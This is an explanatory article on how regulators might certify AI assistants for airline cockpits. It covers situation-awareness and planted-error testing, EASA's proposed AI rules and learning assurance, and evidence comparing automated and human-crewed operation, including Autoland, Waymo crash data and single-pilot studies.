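
Before a crew can fly with the assistant from the Munich flight, its manufacturer has to convince a regulator that the software performs as specified, that people can use it safely, and that crew and software recover when either is wrong. The first is the easiest to measure because engineers can run the software on stored data without putting anyone in a cockpit.

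A high accuracy score doesn't mean that crews will catch the assistant's errors or understand its predictions correctly. Suppose two assistants each predict the fuel on landing correctly on 99% of flights. The first assistant's errors usually come from a missing wind report, and it shows the crew that the report is missing, so crews catch 80% of its errors. The second gives no sign that anything is wrong, and crews catch 10%. Over 10,000 flights, each makes 100 errors, but crews miss 20 of the first assistant's and 90 of the second's. Crews can also misunderstand a correct prediction. If pilots think the figure excludes the final reserve when it includes it, they have less fuel to spare than they believe.

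In aviation, the European specification CS 25.1302 already requires cockpit equipment to behave predictably, let the crew intervene and, as far as practicable, help them manage their own errors. Kirwan points out that such requirements evolved over decades of experience and accidents, and doubts that this approach can keep up with AI. When airlines introduced "glass cockpits", with screens in place of dials, a spate of automation-related accidents followed.

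### Freezing the simulator

Mica Endsley, who defined the three levels of situation awareness, also devised a widely used way to measure them, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Pilots fly a realistic scenario in a simulator. Researchers freeze the simulation at moments the pilots can't predict and blank the displays. The pilots answer questions from memory, and then the flight resumes. Endsley recommends waiting at least three minutes before the first freeze, so that pilots have time to build a picture of the situation, and at least one minute between freezes.

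The questions cover all three levels. On the Munich flight, researchers might ask how much fuel is left, whether that is enough to wait ten minutes, and where the storms will be at landing time. They compare each answer with the simulator's record and accept it if it falls within a tolerance, such as 200 kilograms for fuel.

Freezing has drawbacks. A question about Salzburg may prompt the captain to check Salzburg as soon as the flight resumes. SAGAT also relies on memory, and a captain who can't recall a figure but knows where to find it may be competent. A related method, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), leaves the displays on and measures how quickly the pilot answers. A shared-context assistant probably needs both tests, because its display saves the captain from having to remember everything, but she has to rely on her memory if the display fails.

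### Asking the assistant the same questions

Researchers can ask the assistant the same questions, provided they take its answers from what it had stored at the moment of the freeze. If they ask a language model in words, it may look up or calculate something it did not use for its advice.

Some of the correct answers, such as where the captain intends to go, aren't in the simulator's data. Researchers have to ask her and score the assistant's estimate against her reply. They can also ask her which destination the assistant is preparing for and check her answer against the software's record. The captain and the assistant can fail this part of the test even if both know the weather.

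Suppose researchers freeze the Munich flight at 13:50. The assistant has no radio feed, and the aircraft has not received the latest wind report, which shows a stronger headwind on the way to Vienna.

| Question | Captain | Assistant | True state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is Munich open? | No | No | No |
| Fuel on landing at Vienna if we turn now? | 2.9 tonnes | 2.9 tonnes | 2.3 tonnes |
| Latest time to turn toward Vienna? | 14:10 | 14:10 | 14:02 |
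| Will storms be over Salzburg when we could land there? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has the controller offered a shortcut? | Yes | No | Yes |

The captain and the assistant agree on three answers out of five, but each has only two right. A test that scored only agreement would overrate them, and it would give full marks to software that copied the captain's beliefs.

The two disagreements are easier to correct than the shared errors, because in each disagreement one party has the correct answer and a remark about Salzburg or the shortcut would reveal it. Nothing prompts anyone to question the 2.9 tonnes, because both figures rest on the same old wind report. A crew that turns at 14:08 will land with less than its required reserve, even though every readback sounds correct.

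Researchers can ask the captain and the assistant many of the same yes-or-no questions and check whether both get the same ones wrong more often than chance would produce. If each gets 20% wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the questions. A result of 12% would be evidence of a common source of error, though some questions may just be hard for both.

SAGAT can reveal a mistaken understanding of the situation, but it doesn't show whether anyone will correct it. To test that, researchers have to plant errors. They can give the assistant an old wind report, have the first officer deliberately enter the wrong fuel reserve, or cut off a data source without warning. Then they record whether anyone notices before 14:02 and what the crew does next. In some runs the assistant should be right and the crew wrong, because a crew that rejected every warning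 would pass a test in which every warning was false.

SafeTeam, a European project on assistants for pilots and controllers, assessed accuracy and explainability alongside workload and situational awareness, according to CORDIS. The project also worked with aviation regulators on how to certify such assistants. Innaxis, a research institute in the project, expected that software making probabilistic predictions would require new liability models and risk assessment methods.

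### Evidence for software that learned its behaviour

Conventional avionics software follows a standard called DO-178C, under which engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and each piece of code back to a requirement. A neural network's learned behaviour depends on numerical weights set during training rather than on code of this kind, and no single weight stands for a requirement such as "exclude airports with storms at landing time".

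*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that DO-178C fails for neural networks because they violate its assumption of deterministic behaviour. That is partly misleading, since a network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input. A bigger obstacle than repeatability is the lack of a traceable link between a requirement and the part of the network that meets it.

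EASA's substitute is learning assurance, which shifts much of the scrutiny to the training data and training process. Engineers usually draw development as a V, with requirements going down one side and verification coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for the data and the model, which makes a W.

Testing alone can't close the gap, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues, because no finite set of tests covers every possible input. The numbers are discouraging even if the tests are perfectly representative. After n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly

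p ≈ 3 / n

If 30 crews all recover from a planted error, the true failure rate could still be about 10%. The usual target for catastrophic failures is less than one in a billion flight hours. To show that a system meets it, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without such a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night about 340 years.

Mathematical proof can cover every input within a defined region. Researchers used a program called Reluplex to prove ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. They could do this because a collision-avoidance rule can be written as conditions on distance, angle and speed. Nobody has an equivalent formula for whether an assistant has correctly inferred what the captain wants, so proof is more likely to help with the assistant's fuel estimate than with its inferences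 about the crew.

Operating limits are therefore an important part of the safety case. EASA wants applicants to define an operational domain (the conditions in which the whole system may work) and a more detailed operational design domain (ODD) for the AI inside it. They must then show that their data and tests cover the ODD without gaps. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes one method EASA suggests, which is to divide the range of conditions into boxes and check the data and the model's stability in each. Three parameters with ten intervals each produce 1,000 boxes, but ten parameters produce ten billion, most of which will contain no data.

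A diversion assistant's limits might include the aircraft type, the maximum wind and the age of the weather reports. If the assistant also tracks what the pilots say, its limits should include the languages and accents it can process and what happens when two people talk at once. Its fuel calculation may be within its limits while its record of the crew's plan is outside them, so the assistant should flag the two separately.

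### The November 2025 proposal

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Its general specifications cover Levels 1 and 2, which include assistants that only advise and those that share tasks with the crew. The NPA responds to the EU's AI Act of 2024, whose requirements for high-risk systems cover human oversight, record-keeping and accuracy. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that the agency intends to amend over the whole task, from airworthiness to ground handling.

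The proposal's article on human-centred design is the most relevant to shared context. It calls for operational explainability, shared situational awareness, dynamic task allocation and error management, according to 120magl's blog summary, *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*. The proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that keep learning in operation, and hybrid AI with a high safety impact.

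Whether an assistant's failure could be catastrophic depends partly on the pilots. If they would notice a wrong fuel figure and correct it, the consequences are mild, and the software may need less assurance. Boeing similarly assumed that 737 MAX pilots would recognize and correct an MCAS malfunction. A manufacturer that relies on the crew to catch an error should have to show that crews do catch it, which makes the planted-error tests a required part of the safety assessment. In its paper for the September 2026 conference of civil aviation authorities, EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggests asking applicants whether the human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations.

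The ban on learning in operation limits how far an assistant can adapt to a captain. It can presumably store the day's plan, since storing data isn't training, but it can't retrain itself on how she flies. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that developers would have to train models offline and introduce updates through a controlled, documented process, while operators monitored performance in service.

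Monitoring a shared-context assistant in service may be harder to arrange than training it offline, because much of the performance data would consist of what pilots said, did and looked at. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, wants such data used only with pilots' collective consent and never to punish them. Without the data, the manufacturer can't tell whether the assistant still follows crews correctly after a change in procedures.

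The ECA also objects to rules that could grant AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. Its joint paper with the international pilots' federation, *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), insists that humans keep full control. This seems to rule out Level 2B, where the human has only partial authority. An assistant that followed the whole flight but only gave advice would avoid that objection.

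### Explanations a pilot can use

Operational explainability means giving users the reasons for an output in a form and at a time that suit the task. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Issue 03 separates it from development explainability, the deeper technical account that engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need. A list of the weights behind a fuel estimate might help an investigator but would be useless to a captain on approach.

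Pilots' opinions of an explanation are a poor test of it. Researchers could instead show crews a mixture of right and wrong recommendations, with and without the explanation, and count how many of each they accept. If the explanation makes crews accept more of both, it has made the software more persuasive without making crews better at judging its recommendations. The test also needs a realistic time limit.

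The requirement should cover what the software's figures include as well as the reasons for its recommendations. In the diversion experiment, far more pilots asked what the figures included than why the software had recommended an airport. A label such as "Fuel on landing, wind report from 12:50" would have given the captain a chance at 13:50 to question the figure of 2.9 tonnes.

### Proposed Issue 03 and the safety credit

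EASA released the proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026. The paper extends the earlier guidance to Level 3, to reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and reward) and to symbolic AI (which draws conclusions from stored rules and facts). It has no legal force. Under the proposal, every applicant would have to analyse safety, security and ethics in full. The depth of the other work would depend on how critical the function was and how much authority the AI had.

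The most unusual idea in Issue 03 is credit for net safety benefit. Certification has traditionally assessed the effects of equipment failure and given no credit for accidents the equipment might prevent. Under the proposal, an applicant who shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall could have the system's required assurance level lowered by one step. The credit would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take the level below a fixed minimum, and an EASA board would judge each case.

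A shared-context assistant could be a good candidate because much of its value would come from mistakes that crews didn't make, but that value would be hard to demonstrate. The applicant would need to compare crews with and without the assistant, including in situations where it misleads them. A diversion assistant might save crews several minutes after an engine failure but send more of them to an overcrowded airport. Averaging over the scenarios requires an estimate of how often each occurs, and the manufacturer would benefit from an estimate that favors the assistant.

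Issue 03 also allows evidence from "shadow operations", in which the system runs on real flights to collect data before anyone relies on it. Engineers could learn a lot about missing inputs and false alarms this way. But if the crew never sees the output, shadow operations can't show how pilots would react to it.

Neither the NPA nor Issue 03 was final in September 2026. Ryan reported on 10 September that the NPA's comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* had listed a second proposal for 2026, which will adapt the general rules to airworthiness, flight operations and other domains. Industry groups are writing a standard, ED-324, to support certification.

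| Document | Legal force | Latest reported status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NPA 2025-07 | None until EASA and the EU adopt rules | Awaiting EASA's responses to comments, September 2026 |
| Second proposal | None | Still to come, September 2026 |
| Concept paper, Issue 03 | None; guidance only | Comments closed 12 August 2026; EASA still called it "proposed" in September |
| ED-324 | An industry standard, not a law | In development, with a target of December 2026 |

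Approvals may take much longer than the paperwork. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flying school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA doesn't expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035.

### Whether language models are allowed

The AI Act does not ban language models from safety-critical systems, although Kirwan wrote in 2025 that it currently rules them out because they invent answers. Article 5 lists the practices the Act prohibits, such as social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation, and using a language model is not among them. A separate chapter regulates general-purpose AI models, which include large language models. For aviation, Article 108 requires regulators to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write new rules. Those requirements include accuracy and robustness, which a model that invents procedures would struggle to meet, but they do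 not exclude language models as a type.

A slide by Waller in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* gives language models as an example of hybrid AI within the "technological scope of AI requiring guidance", but this doesn't mean they are permitted. The NPA excludes hybrid AI with a high safety impact, and 120magl's summary lists generative AI among the techniques left for later. Issue 03 would open a route for ready-made models, including language models, with strict limits on criticality and careful evaluation of their performance.

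A language model is not illegal in a cockpit as such, but European rules don't yet offer an established way to certify one, and the proposals would keep it away from the most critical functions. A model that finds a checklist for the crew to read is more likely to be certified than one that changes the aircraft's altitude. The manufacturer would also have to control which version of the model the crew uses, because if the supplier replaced it, the manufacturer would have no evidence for the new version.

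### HAIKU's 165 requirements

The rules and proposals set broad objectives, which designers still need to turn into decisions about displays, training and procedures. HAIKU, a European research project, wrote 165 human-factors requirements for this purpose, in eight areas from human-centred design to organisational readiness. They go beyond a regulator's list by also covering staff competence, well-being and how an organisation works. Kirwan includes these topics because they affect whether people accept the technology and whether they detect its errors.

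The project applied the set of requirements to three prototypes from earlier tests: FOCUS, which helps a startled pilot; COMBI, which proposes diversion airports; and ISA, which sequences aircraft in a control tower. Kirwan judged success by whether the requirements led to new insights and design improvements that convinced the project teams. Early results suggested that the requirements suited designs at different stages and with different degrees of autonomy, and that the teams accepted them as a way of working.

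The teams mainly changed how they examined their designs. A convincing design review is useful, but it doesn't show that pilots or controllers then made fewer errors. For example, a requirement that FOCUS's attention alerts be reliable would lead designers to notice red boxes that stay on after the pilot has looked, but only another simulator trial could establish that a new eye tracker had solved the problem. Similarly, a review of ISA can call for a warning when the controller's screen stops updating, but a test has to show that a busy controller notices the warning.

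### The FAA's approach

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the US Federal Aviation Administration aims to work within existing aviation rules as far as possible, start with lower-risk uses and rely on industry standards. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation and therefore needs assurance throughout its use. EASA's proposal makes the same distinction but excludes "learning" AI for now.

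The agencies differ more over teamwork. The FAA's roadmap has no scale of authority like EASA's. It treats AI as a tool for which people remain responsible, and one of its principles is to avoid personifying AI. EASA shares some of this caution but has gone much further in specifying what information people and AI systems should have about each other.

Both agencies can consider an application before general AI rules exist, because they can write special conditions for a design that existing rules don't cover. EASA's special condition on machine learning followed a proposal to build a neural network into a system, according to the EASA explanation included in the UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*. The FAA's version of the cockpit rule, 14 CFR 25.1302, also has much the same requirements for predictable behaviour and error management as EASA's.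 A manufacturer could therefore submit the same freeze tests and planted-error trials to both agencies, even though only EASA has proposed an explicit requirement for shared awareness.

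## Safety compared with fully automated control

EASA's proposed rules for Levels 1 and 2 assume that a pilot will be there to use the assistant. But software that tracks weather, fuel and traffic might take over the first officer's job, and perhaps eventually the captain's. Whether this would make flying safer depends on which accidents each pilot prevents and which they cause.

### Four ways to run a flight

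The table compares four arrangements with today's airliner, which has two pilots and conventional automation.

| Arrangement | Failures it removes or reduces | Failures it adds or makes worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two pilots with an assistant | Some mistakes that both pilots would miss | Wrong advice that both pilots accept; task transfers that one party misses |
| One pilot with an assistant | Misunderstandings and conflict between pilots | If the pilot collapses, only software is left; no second person checks decisions or helps in conditions the software can't handle |
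| Automation with a remote supervisor | Incapacitation, fatigue and violence in the cockpit | Lost or delayed data links; handovers to someone who hasn't followed the flight; attacks on the link |
| Automation alone | All of the above, including handovers and dependence on a supervisor's link | Nobody to help in conditions outside the design; one software fault can affect a whole fleet |

Taking over from automation is hardest for a remote supervisor. The pilots of Air France 447 were aboard when the autopilot disconnected, and they still lost track of what the aircraft was doing. A supervisor on the ground may be dealing with another flight when help is needed.

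Suppose one supervisor looks after 20 aircraft, and each needs attention 1% of the time. If those times are independent, two or more aircraft will need attention at once only about 1.7% of the time. But when storms close Munich airport, every aircraft bound there needs a new plan within the same few minutes.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo, which operates driverless cars there, says its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and some stood still at junctions waiting for an answer, which an airliner in flight can't do.

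It also needs a plan for losing the link altogether. If the link to the Munich flight drops at 13:50, the aircraft has to follow a rule that controllers already know. A rule written before departure might send it to Nuremberg, the alternate in the flight plan, which has closed too. A better rule would update during the flight, and the supervisor and controllers would need the latest version before the link failed.

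### How often both miss the same hazard

A common argument for keeping a pilot beside the software is that both would have to fail at once. Suppose the AI misses 1 hazard in 1,000 and the pilot misses 1 in 100. The probability that both miss the same one is

P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(pilot misses, given that the AI missed)

If the AI's misses and the pilot's are independent, the chance that both miss a hazard is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000. But a pilot who expects a warning may take silence as a sign that all is well. If the AI's silence makes her miss half of the hazards it missed, the chance is 1/1,000 × 1/2, or 1 in 2,000. That is 50 times the independent figure and only half the miss rate of the AI alone. The assumed half is not far from the result of Skitka's experiment, in which students missed 41% of the events that their aid failed to announce.

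The pilot can also do harm by overriding the AI when it is right. Let w be the probability that she does this when the AI has correctly detected a hazard, and suppose that each wrong override is as harmful as a missed hazard. The pair is then worse than the AI alone if

(1/1,000 × 1/2) + (999/1,000 × w) > 1/1,000

which works out as w greater than about 1 in 2,000.

| Arrangement | Wrong overrides | Failures per million hazards |
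| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot alone | – | 10,000 |
| AI alone | – | 1,000 |
| Pair, independent misses | None | 10 |
| Pair, pilot misses half of what the AI missed | None | 500 |
| Same | 1 in 10,000 | 600 |
| Same | 1 in 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Same | 1 in 1,000 | 1,500 |

The threshold depends on how often a wrong override leads to harm. If only one in ten does, the pilot can make ten times as many before the pair becomes worse than the AI alone. But she can also intervene wrongly when there is no hazard. If there are 1,000 moments without a hazard for every hazard, and such interventions are just as harmful, the pair becomes worse than the AI if she intervenes in more than about one in two million of those moments.

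All of this assumes conditions the AI was designed for. Suppose that in unfamiliar conditions the AI misses 1 hazard in 10, and the pilot still misses half of those. The pair then does better than the AI alone as long as she wrongly overrides fewer than about 1 in 18 of the AI's correct responses. A pilot who reduces safety on routine flights could therefore improve it in unfamiliar conditions. However, airlines have to decide whether to put a pilot on board before they know which conditions the flight will meet.

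### Autoland's first emergency

Garmin Autoland, which the FAA first certified in 2020 on a small Piper aircraft, can finish a flight without a pilot. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot seems unable to fly. It chooses an airport based on factors such as weather, terrain, fuel and runway length. It then broadcasts its plan by radio in a synthetic voice, lands the aircraft and stops it on the runway.

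Its first emergency use came on 20 December 2025, the same day as the San Francisco power cut. The system activated automatically after a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air B200 with no passengers aboard lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet over Colorado. According to FLYING Magazine, the two pilots were conscious but chose to leave the system engaged and monitor it because of difficult flying conditions. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quotes the FAA as saying that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control. The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

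The landing shows that the system can handle a real emergency from activation to touchdown, but not that the aircraft would have crashed without it. Thurber (2025), in *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*, quotes the operator praising the pilots' "exceptional judgment", and they were there to take over if the software failed. The software assessed the aircraft's situation correctly, but its radio message wrongly reported that a pilot was incapacitated. The mistake did no harm here because controllers should assume the worst when they hear such a message.

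An emergency landing is also easier than a normal flight in one respect, because controllers clear other traffic out of the way, which they couldn't do for every arrival at Munich. But when a pilot flying alone collapses, the alternative to Autoland is no pilot at all, so even a moderately reliable system would be a great improvement.

### Merlin, Reliable Robotics and the missing flights

Two American companies want to automate whole flights rather than only emergencies. In November 2023, Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine cargo aircraft, for about 12 minutes near Hollister, California, with nobody on board. A remote pilot supervised from the company's control centre in Mountain View, so this was the third arrangement in the table, not the fourth. Merlin is developing software to fly existing aircraft from takeoff to touchdown, starting with smaller crews. It has tested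 the software in a Caravan in New Zealand with pilots aboard and has a US military contract to adapt it for the C-130J transport.

Larger aircraft can also fly themselves in tests. A photograph published by FLYER shows an Airbus A350 that taxied, took off and landed by itself while two pilots held their hands just over the controls.

These flights show that the technology works in the conditions tested. They provide almost no evidence about accident rates, because airline flying is already so safe. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one in about 5.8 million. An automated airliner would need about 17 million flights without a fatal accident to show that it was at least as safe, by the 3/n rule for tests without a failure. Test programmes have flown far fewer flights, and the flights would also have to cover the same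 weather, airports and failures that airlines encounter.

Developers can learn from less serious events, such as unstable approaches, without waiting for crashes. But this works only if the same events lead to crashes with and without pilots. For example, software might fly a stable approach every time but handle a birdstrike badly.

### What driverless cars can show

Driverless cars, unlike automated aircraft, have been used enough to compare their crash rates with those of human operators. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared the crash rates of Waymo's cars and human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Most of the researchers worked for Waymo, but US rules require the company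 to report crashes to the government, so outsiders can check much of the data.

The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its sister organisation examined insurance and crash data in 2024 and found little evidence that driver assistance, in which software steers and controls speed while a person supervises, prevents crashes. Tesla reported one crash per 7.44 million miles with its Autopilot system in use in the first quarter of 2025, compared with a US average of one per 702,000 miles, but the two figures are poorly matched. Drivers mostly used Autopilot on motorways, where crashes per mile are rarer, and Teslas are newer than the average car. Tesla also counted only crashes in which an airbag or similar device went off, while the national figure included milder ones.

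*Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024), a study done with the insurer Swiss Re, offers a fairer comparison. It compared liability claims for Waymo's cars over 25.3 million miles with claims for human-driven cars insured in the same areas. One group of the human-driven cars consisted of recent models, which often have features such as automatic emergency braking.

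| Waymo's cars compared with | Property damage claims | Bodily injury claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All human-driven cars | 88% lower | 92% lower |
| Recent models | 86% lower | 90% lower |

The study compares the same outcome in the same area for both groups, which avoids the worst problems with Tesla's comparison. But the human drivers also used motorways, and having a feature fitted doesn't mean a driver was using it, so the study doesn't directly compare driverless cars with supervised automation. Waymo had only two injury claims, but even seven would have been far fewer than the roughly 20 expected from recent human-driven cars.

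These results are good evidence that full automation can be safer than human control, and that adding a human supervisor does not necessarily make it safer. But they only partly apply to aviation. Waymo's cars are safer than a population of drivers that includes people who are drunk, tired or texting, whereas an automated airliner has to be safer than two trained professionals flying a well-maintained aircraft. A car in difficulty can usually stop within seconds, but an airliner has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. Waymo's cars also still rely on remote human help for some decisions, as the power cut showed.

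### Accidents that never happened

Accident statistics leave out the crashes that pilots prevent, and an example with mostly invented numbers shows how much this matters. Out of 10 million flights, 2 million would have a technical malfunction by Pritchett's figure of 20%. If 1 in 100,000 of these would crash without a pilot's help, pilots prevent 20 crashes. If pilots also cause two, the accident record shows only those two, and a company could cite it as a reason to remove pilots. Removing them would eliminate the two crashes, but the automation would then have to handle the 20 dangerous flights by itself. There would be one crash instead of two if it saved 95% of those flights, but four if it saved 80%.

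Safety statistics can obscure even a famous case of a crew saving a flight. In November 2010, an engine on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, burst shortly after takeoff from Singapore and damaged many other systems. The crew spent about 50 minutes working through a long series of failure messages, then landed with no injuries among the 469 people on board. Investigators classified the flight as an accident, and in a count of deaths it is the same as an uneventful flight.

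Crash counts also leave out the crashes that automation prevents, such as when a warning makes a crew climb away from a mountain. To compare pilots with software, researchers would have to find dangerous situations in recorded flight data and confidential reports, then test in a simulator how often pilots and software can each resolve them. The simulator would need to include ambiguous failures and missing data, because testing only faults that engineers already know how to detect would favour the software.

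### One pilot awake in cruise

Airlines could also remove a pilot for only part of the flight. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one pilot flies alone during cruise while the other rests, and both are in the cockpit for takeoff and landing. Single-pilot operations would have one pilot for the whole flight. Current European rules require two pilots for commercial flights in any jet aeroplane or in an aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats.

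Dutch and German research centres studied for EASA whether eMCO could be as safe as flying with two pilots throughout. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) draw on literature reviews, interviews, a survey and two sets of simulator experiments, and conclude that nobody can currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety.

Pilots already fly alone during "controlled rest", when the other pilot may nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes and then has 20 minutes to wake up fully. But the eMCO segments in the study would last 120 to 150 minutes, and the resting pilot would leave the cockpit. In one simulator experiment, 80% of the crews reported high levels of fatigue during the segment. Pilots flying alone were bored, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

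If a lone pilot collapses, the software has to detect it. Rutten and colleagues put the probability of sudden, complete incapacitation among pilots aged 55 to 65 at around one in a million, presumably per flight hour, which would mean about ten cases in 10 million hours of solo flying. In a 1971 experiment with simulated subtle incapacitation, the pilots' colleagues took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice, averaging 90 seconds. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that detects every kind of incapacitation. A system that checks for odd control inputs has little data to use in cruise, when a healthy pilot may not touch anything for a long time.

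*Single Pilot Operations?*, by Malta's accident investigators (BAAI), describes a co-pilot who became incapacitated while the captain was out of the cockpit, which nobody noticed for several minutes. Routine medical examinations could not have detected the condition unless the co-pilot had already had symptoms. An incapacitated pilot can also interfere with the flight controls. AeroInside's *Flybe DH8D near Dublin on Apr 27th 2016, incapacitated first officer interferes* (2017) describes a first officer who did so after falling ill. A colleague can move the pilot's hand or foot away, but an AI assistant would need a way to ignore an incapacitated pilot's inputs without also ignoring a healthy pilot's.

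Waking the second pilot only partly solves the problem. Grogginess after sleep, known as sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. The simulator experiments found no effect of sleep inertia on crew performance, but few crews took part. When researchers tested an engine fire after an interrupted rest, the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit, though for less than three minutes. In another experiment, most pilots had difficulty keeping to the required recovery period, especially when the captain was resting. During a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The resting pilot would have to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask within that time.

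In one experiment, a pilot flying alone during a medical emergency chose an unsuitable diversion airport, the kind of error that a shared-context assistant should catch. The crew corrected it only when the second pilot returned and they worked through the FOR-DEC decision-making method together. Rutten and colleagues think software could cross-check some predictable tasks, but they think current technology can't cross-check all tasks and decisions. They also recommend preparing diversion plans before the flight and giving the returning pilot a summary of what has changed. An assistant could keep both the plans and the summary up to date.

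Some obstacles come from pilots' physical needs, not from software. The lone pilot has to stay strapped in for more than two hours, and healthy pilots go to the toilet about that often. A pilot who can't wait has to leave the controls to a colleague who has just woken up.

The study could not test the systems that manufacturers plan to use for eMCO, because manufacturers had not given the researchers the details. "Cannot be demonstrated" therefore doesn't mean that the study found eMCO to be dangerous. EASA limits its conclusion to current cockpit designs, and it wants evidence that new "Smart Cockpit" functions benefit two-pilot operations before it considers smaller crews. That order is sensible for an AI co-pilot because, while two pilots are there, the crew may catch something the assistant misses, and engineers can learn how often that happens. Without the second pilot, the same miss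 may cause an accident.

### The pilots' position, and who stands to gain

The European Cockpit Association (ECA) opposed both concepts before the study ended. In its position paper, it objects to having fewer highly qualified safety professionals in the cockpit and treats eMCO as a step toward single-pilot flying. After EASA published the study's results in June 2025, pilot bodies including the international federation IFALPA said the results validated their concerns. According to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, they also acknowledged that the study was "not a final verdict".

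Fatigue among today's crews is part of their argument. Daleo (2026), in *Survey*, reports that more than three-quarters of some 7,200 pilots surveyed by the ECA said they had experienced "microsleeps". The pilots who chose to answer may have been more tired than average, and the ECA has an interest in shorter duty hours. If the figure is even roughly right, though, it is a reason to worry about leaving one pilot alone for two hours. It also weakens the assumption that two pilots are always both alert, and is a good reason to monitor crews of any size for drowsiness.

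Pilots' unions have jobs to protect. The International Transport Workers' Federation openly links crew reductions to job losses in *Safety Starts With 2*, which calls reduced crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation" and warns that cuts in the cockpit would lead to cuts elsewhere in aviation. Manufacturers want to sell new aircraft and systems, and airlines could save on salaries and staff long flights more easily. Each party therefore has a reason to emphasise different evidence, though these interests don't determine who is right about sleep inertia.

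The size of the saving is in dispute. Rutten and colleagues expect little economic benefit because they found no sign that regulators would relax the limits on pilots' working hours. Yet their report describes the aim of eMCO as reducing the number of pilots required on long-haul flights, which now often carry a third or fourth pilot so that crews can rest in turn. Airlines would save a good deal if two pilots could do the work of three, but if the limits stay as they are, airlines would pay for new equipment and training and get little in return.

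*FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ended a 40-year exemption that let one pilot fly certain business jets certified for two, a change that affects about 1,250 aircraft. *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft* (Htin, 2026) gives the date as 29 September 2026. The FAA was not judging AI co-pilots, since these are conventional aircraft.

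### The attack on flydubai Flight 1073

The following day, 30 September, a flydubai co-pilot allegedly attacked his captain with the cockpit's emergency axe on a flight from Dubai to Tel Aviv. Most of the details emerged in October. Prosecutors in the United Arab Emirates say he planned to crash the Boeing 737 into the passenger terminal at Ben Gurion Airport (Pavithran, *flydubai incident*, 2026). The plane was carrying 182 people (The New Indian Express, *UAE says co-pilot attacked captain on FlyDubai flight with cockpit's crash axe*, 2026). The investigation is still open.

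The aircraft lost 16,000 feet in 30 seconds, according to The Straits Times' *Captain of flydubai plane describes blocking axe blows as co-pilot attacked* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Why were there two extra pilots aboard during the attempted flydubai hijacking?* uses flight-tracking data to put the drop at nearly 14,000 feet. Accounts also differ on how help got into the cockpit. The captain says he reached for the knob that opens the cockpit door while blocking blows to his head. Prosecutors say a pilot travelling to operate the return flight saw the door opening and closing oddly and got in with the access code. Passengers and crew then restrained the attacker, and the two return-flight pilots landed the aircraft at Tabuk, Saudi Arabia.

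The president of the Federation of Indian Pilots said the aircraft would have crashed without a third pilot, according to Prokerala's *Flydubai aircraft would have crashed without a third pilot* (2026). He may well be right, since the co-pilot had attacked and badly injured the captain. But this is not straightforward evidence for two-pilot crews, because the two of them were the normal crew. A source told The Jerusalem Post that the two pilots who landed the aircraft were on board only because a longer route could have pushed the original crew past its permitted working hours.

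A second pilot might try to crash the plane or stop a colleague from doing so. Suppose each pilot has the same very small probability q of trying to crash a given flight, and a colleague who is present would save the flight with probability r. With two pilots, the probability of a deliberate crash is about 2q(1 − r). With one pilot and nobody able to intervene, it is q. Two pilots are safer if r is more than one half.

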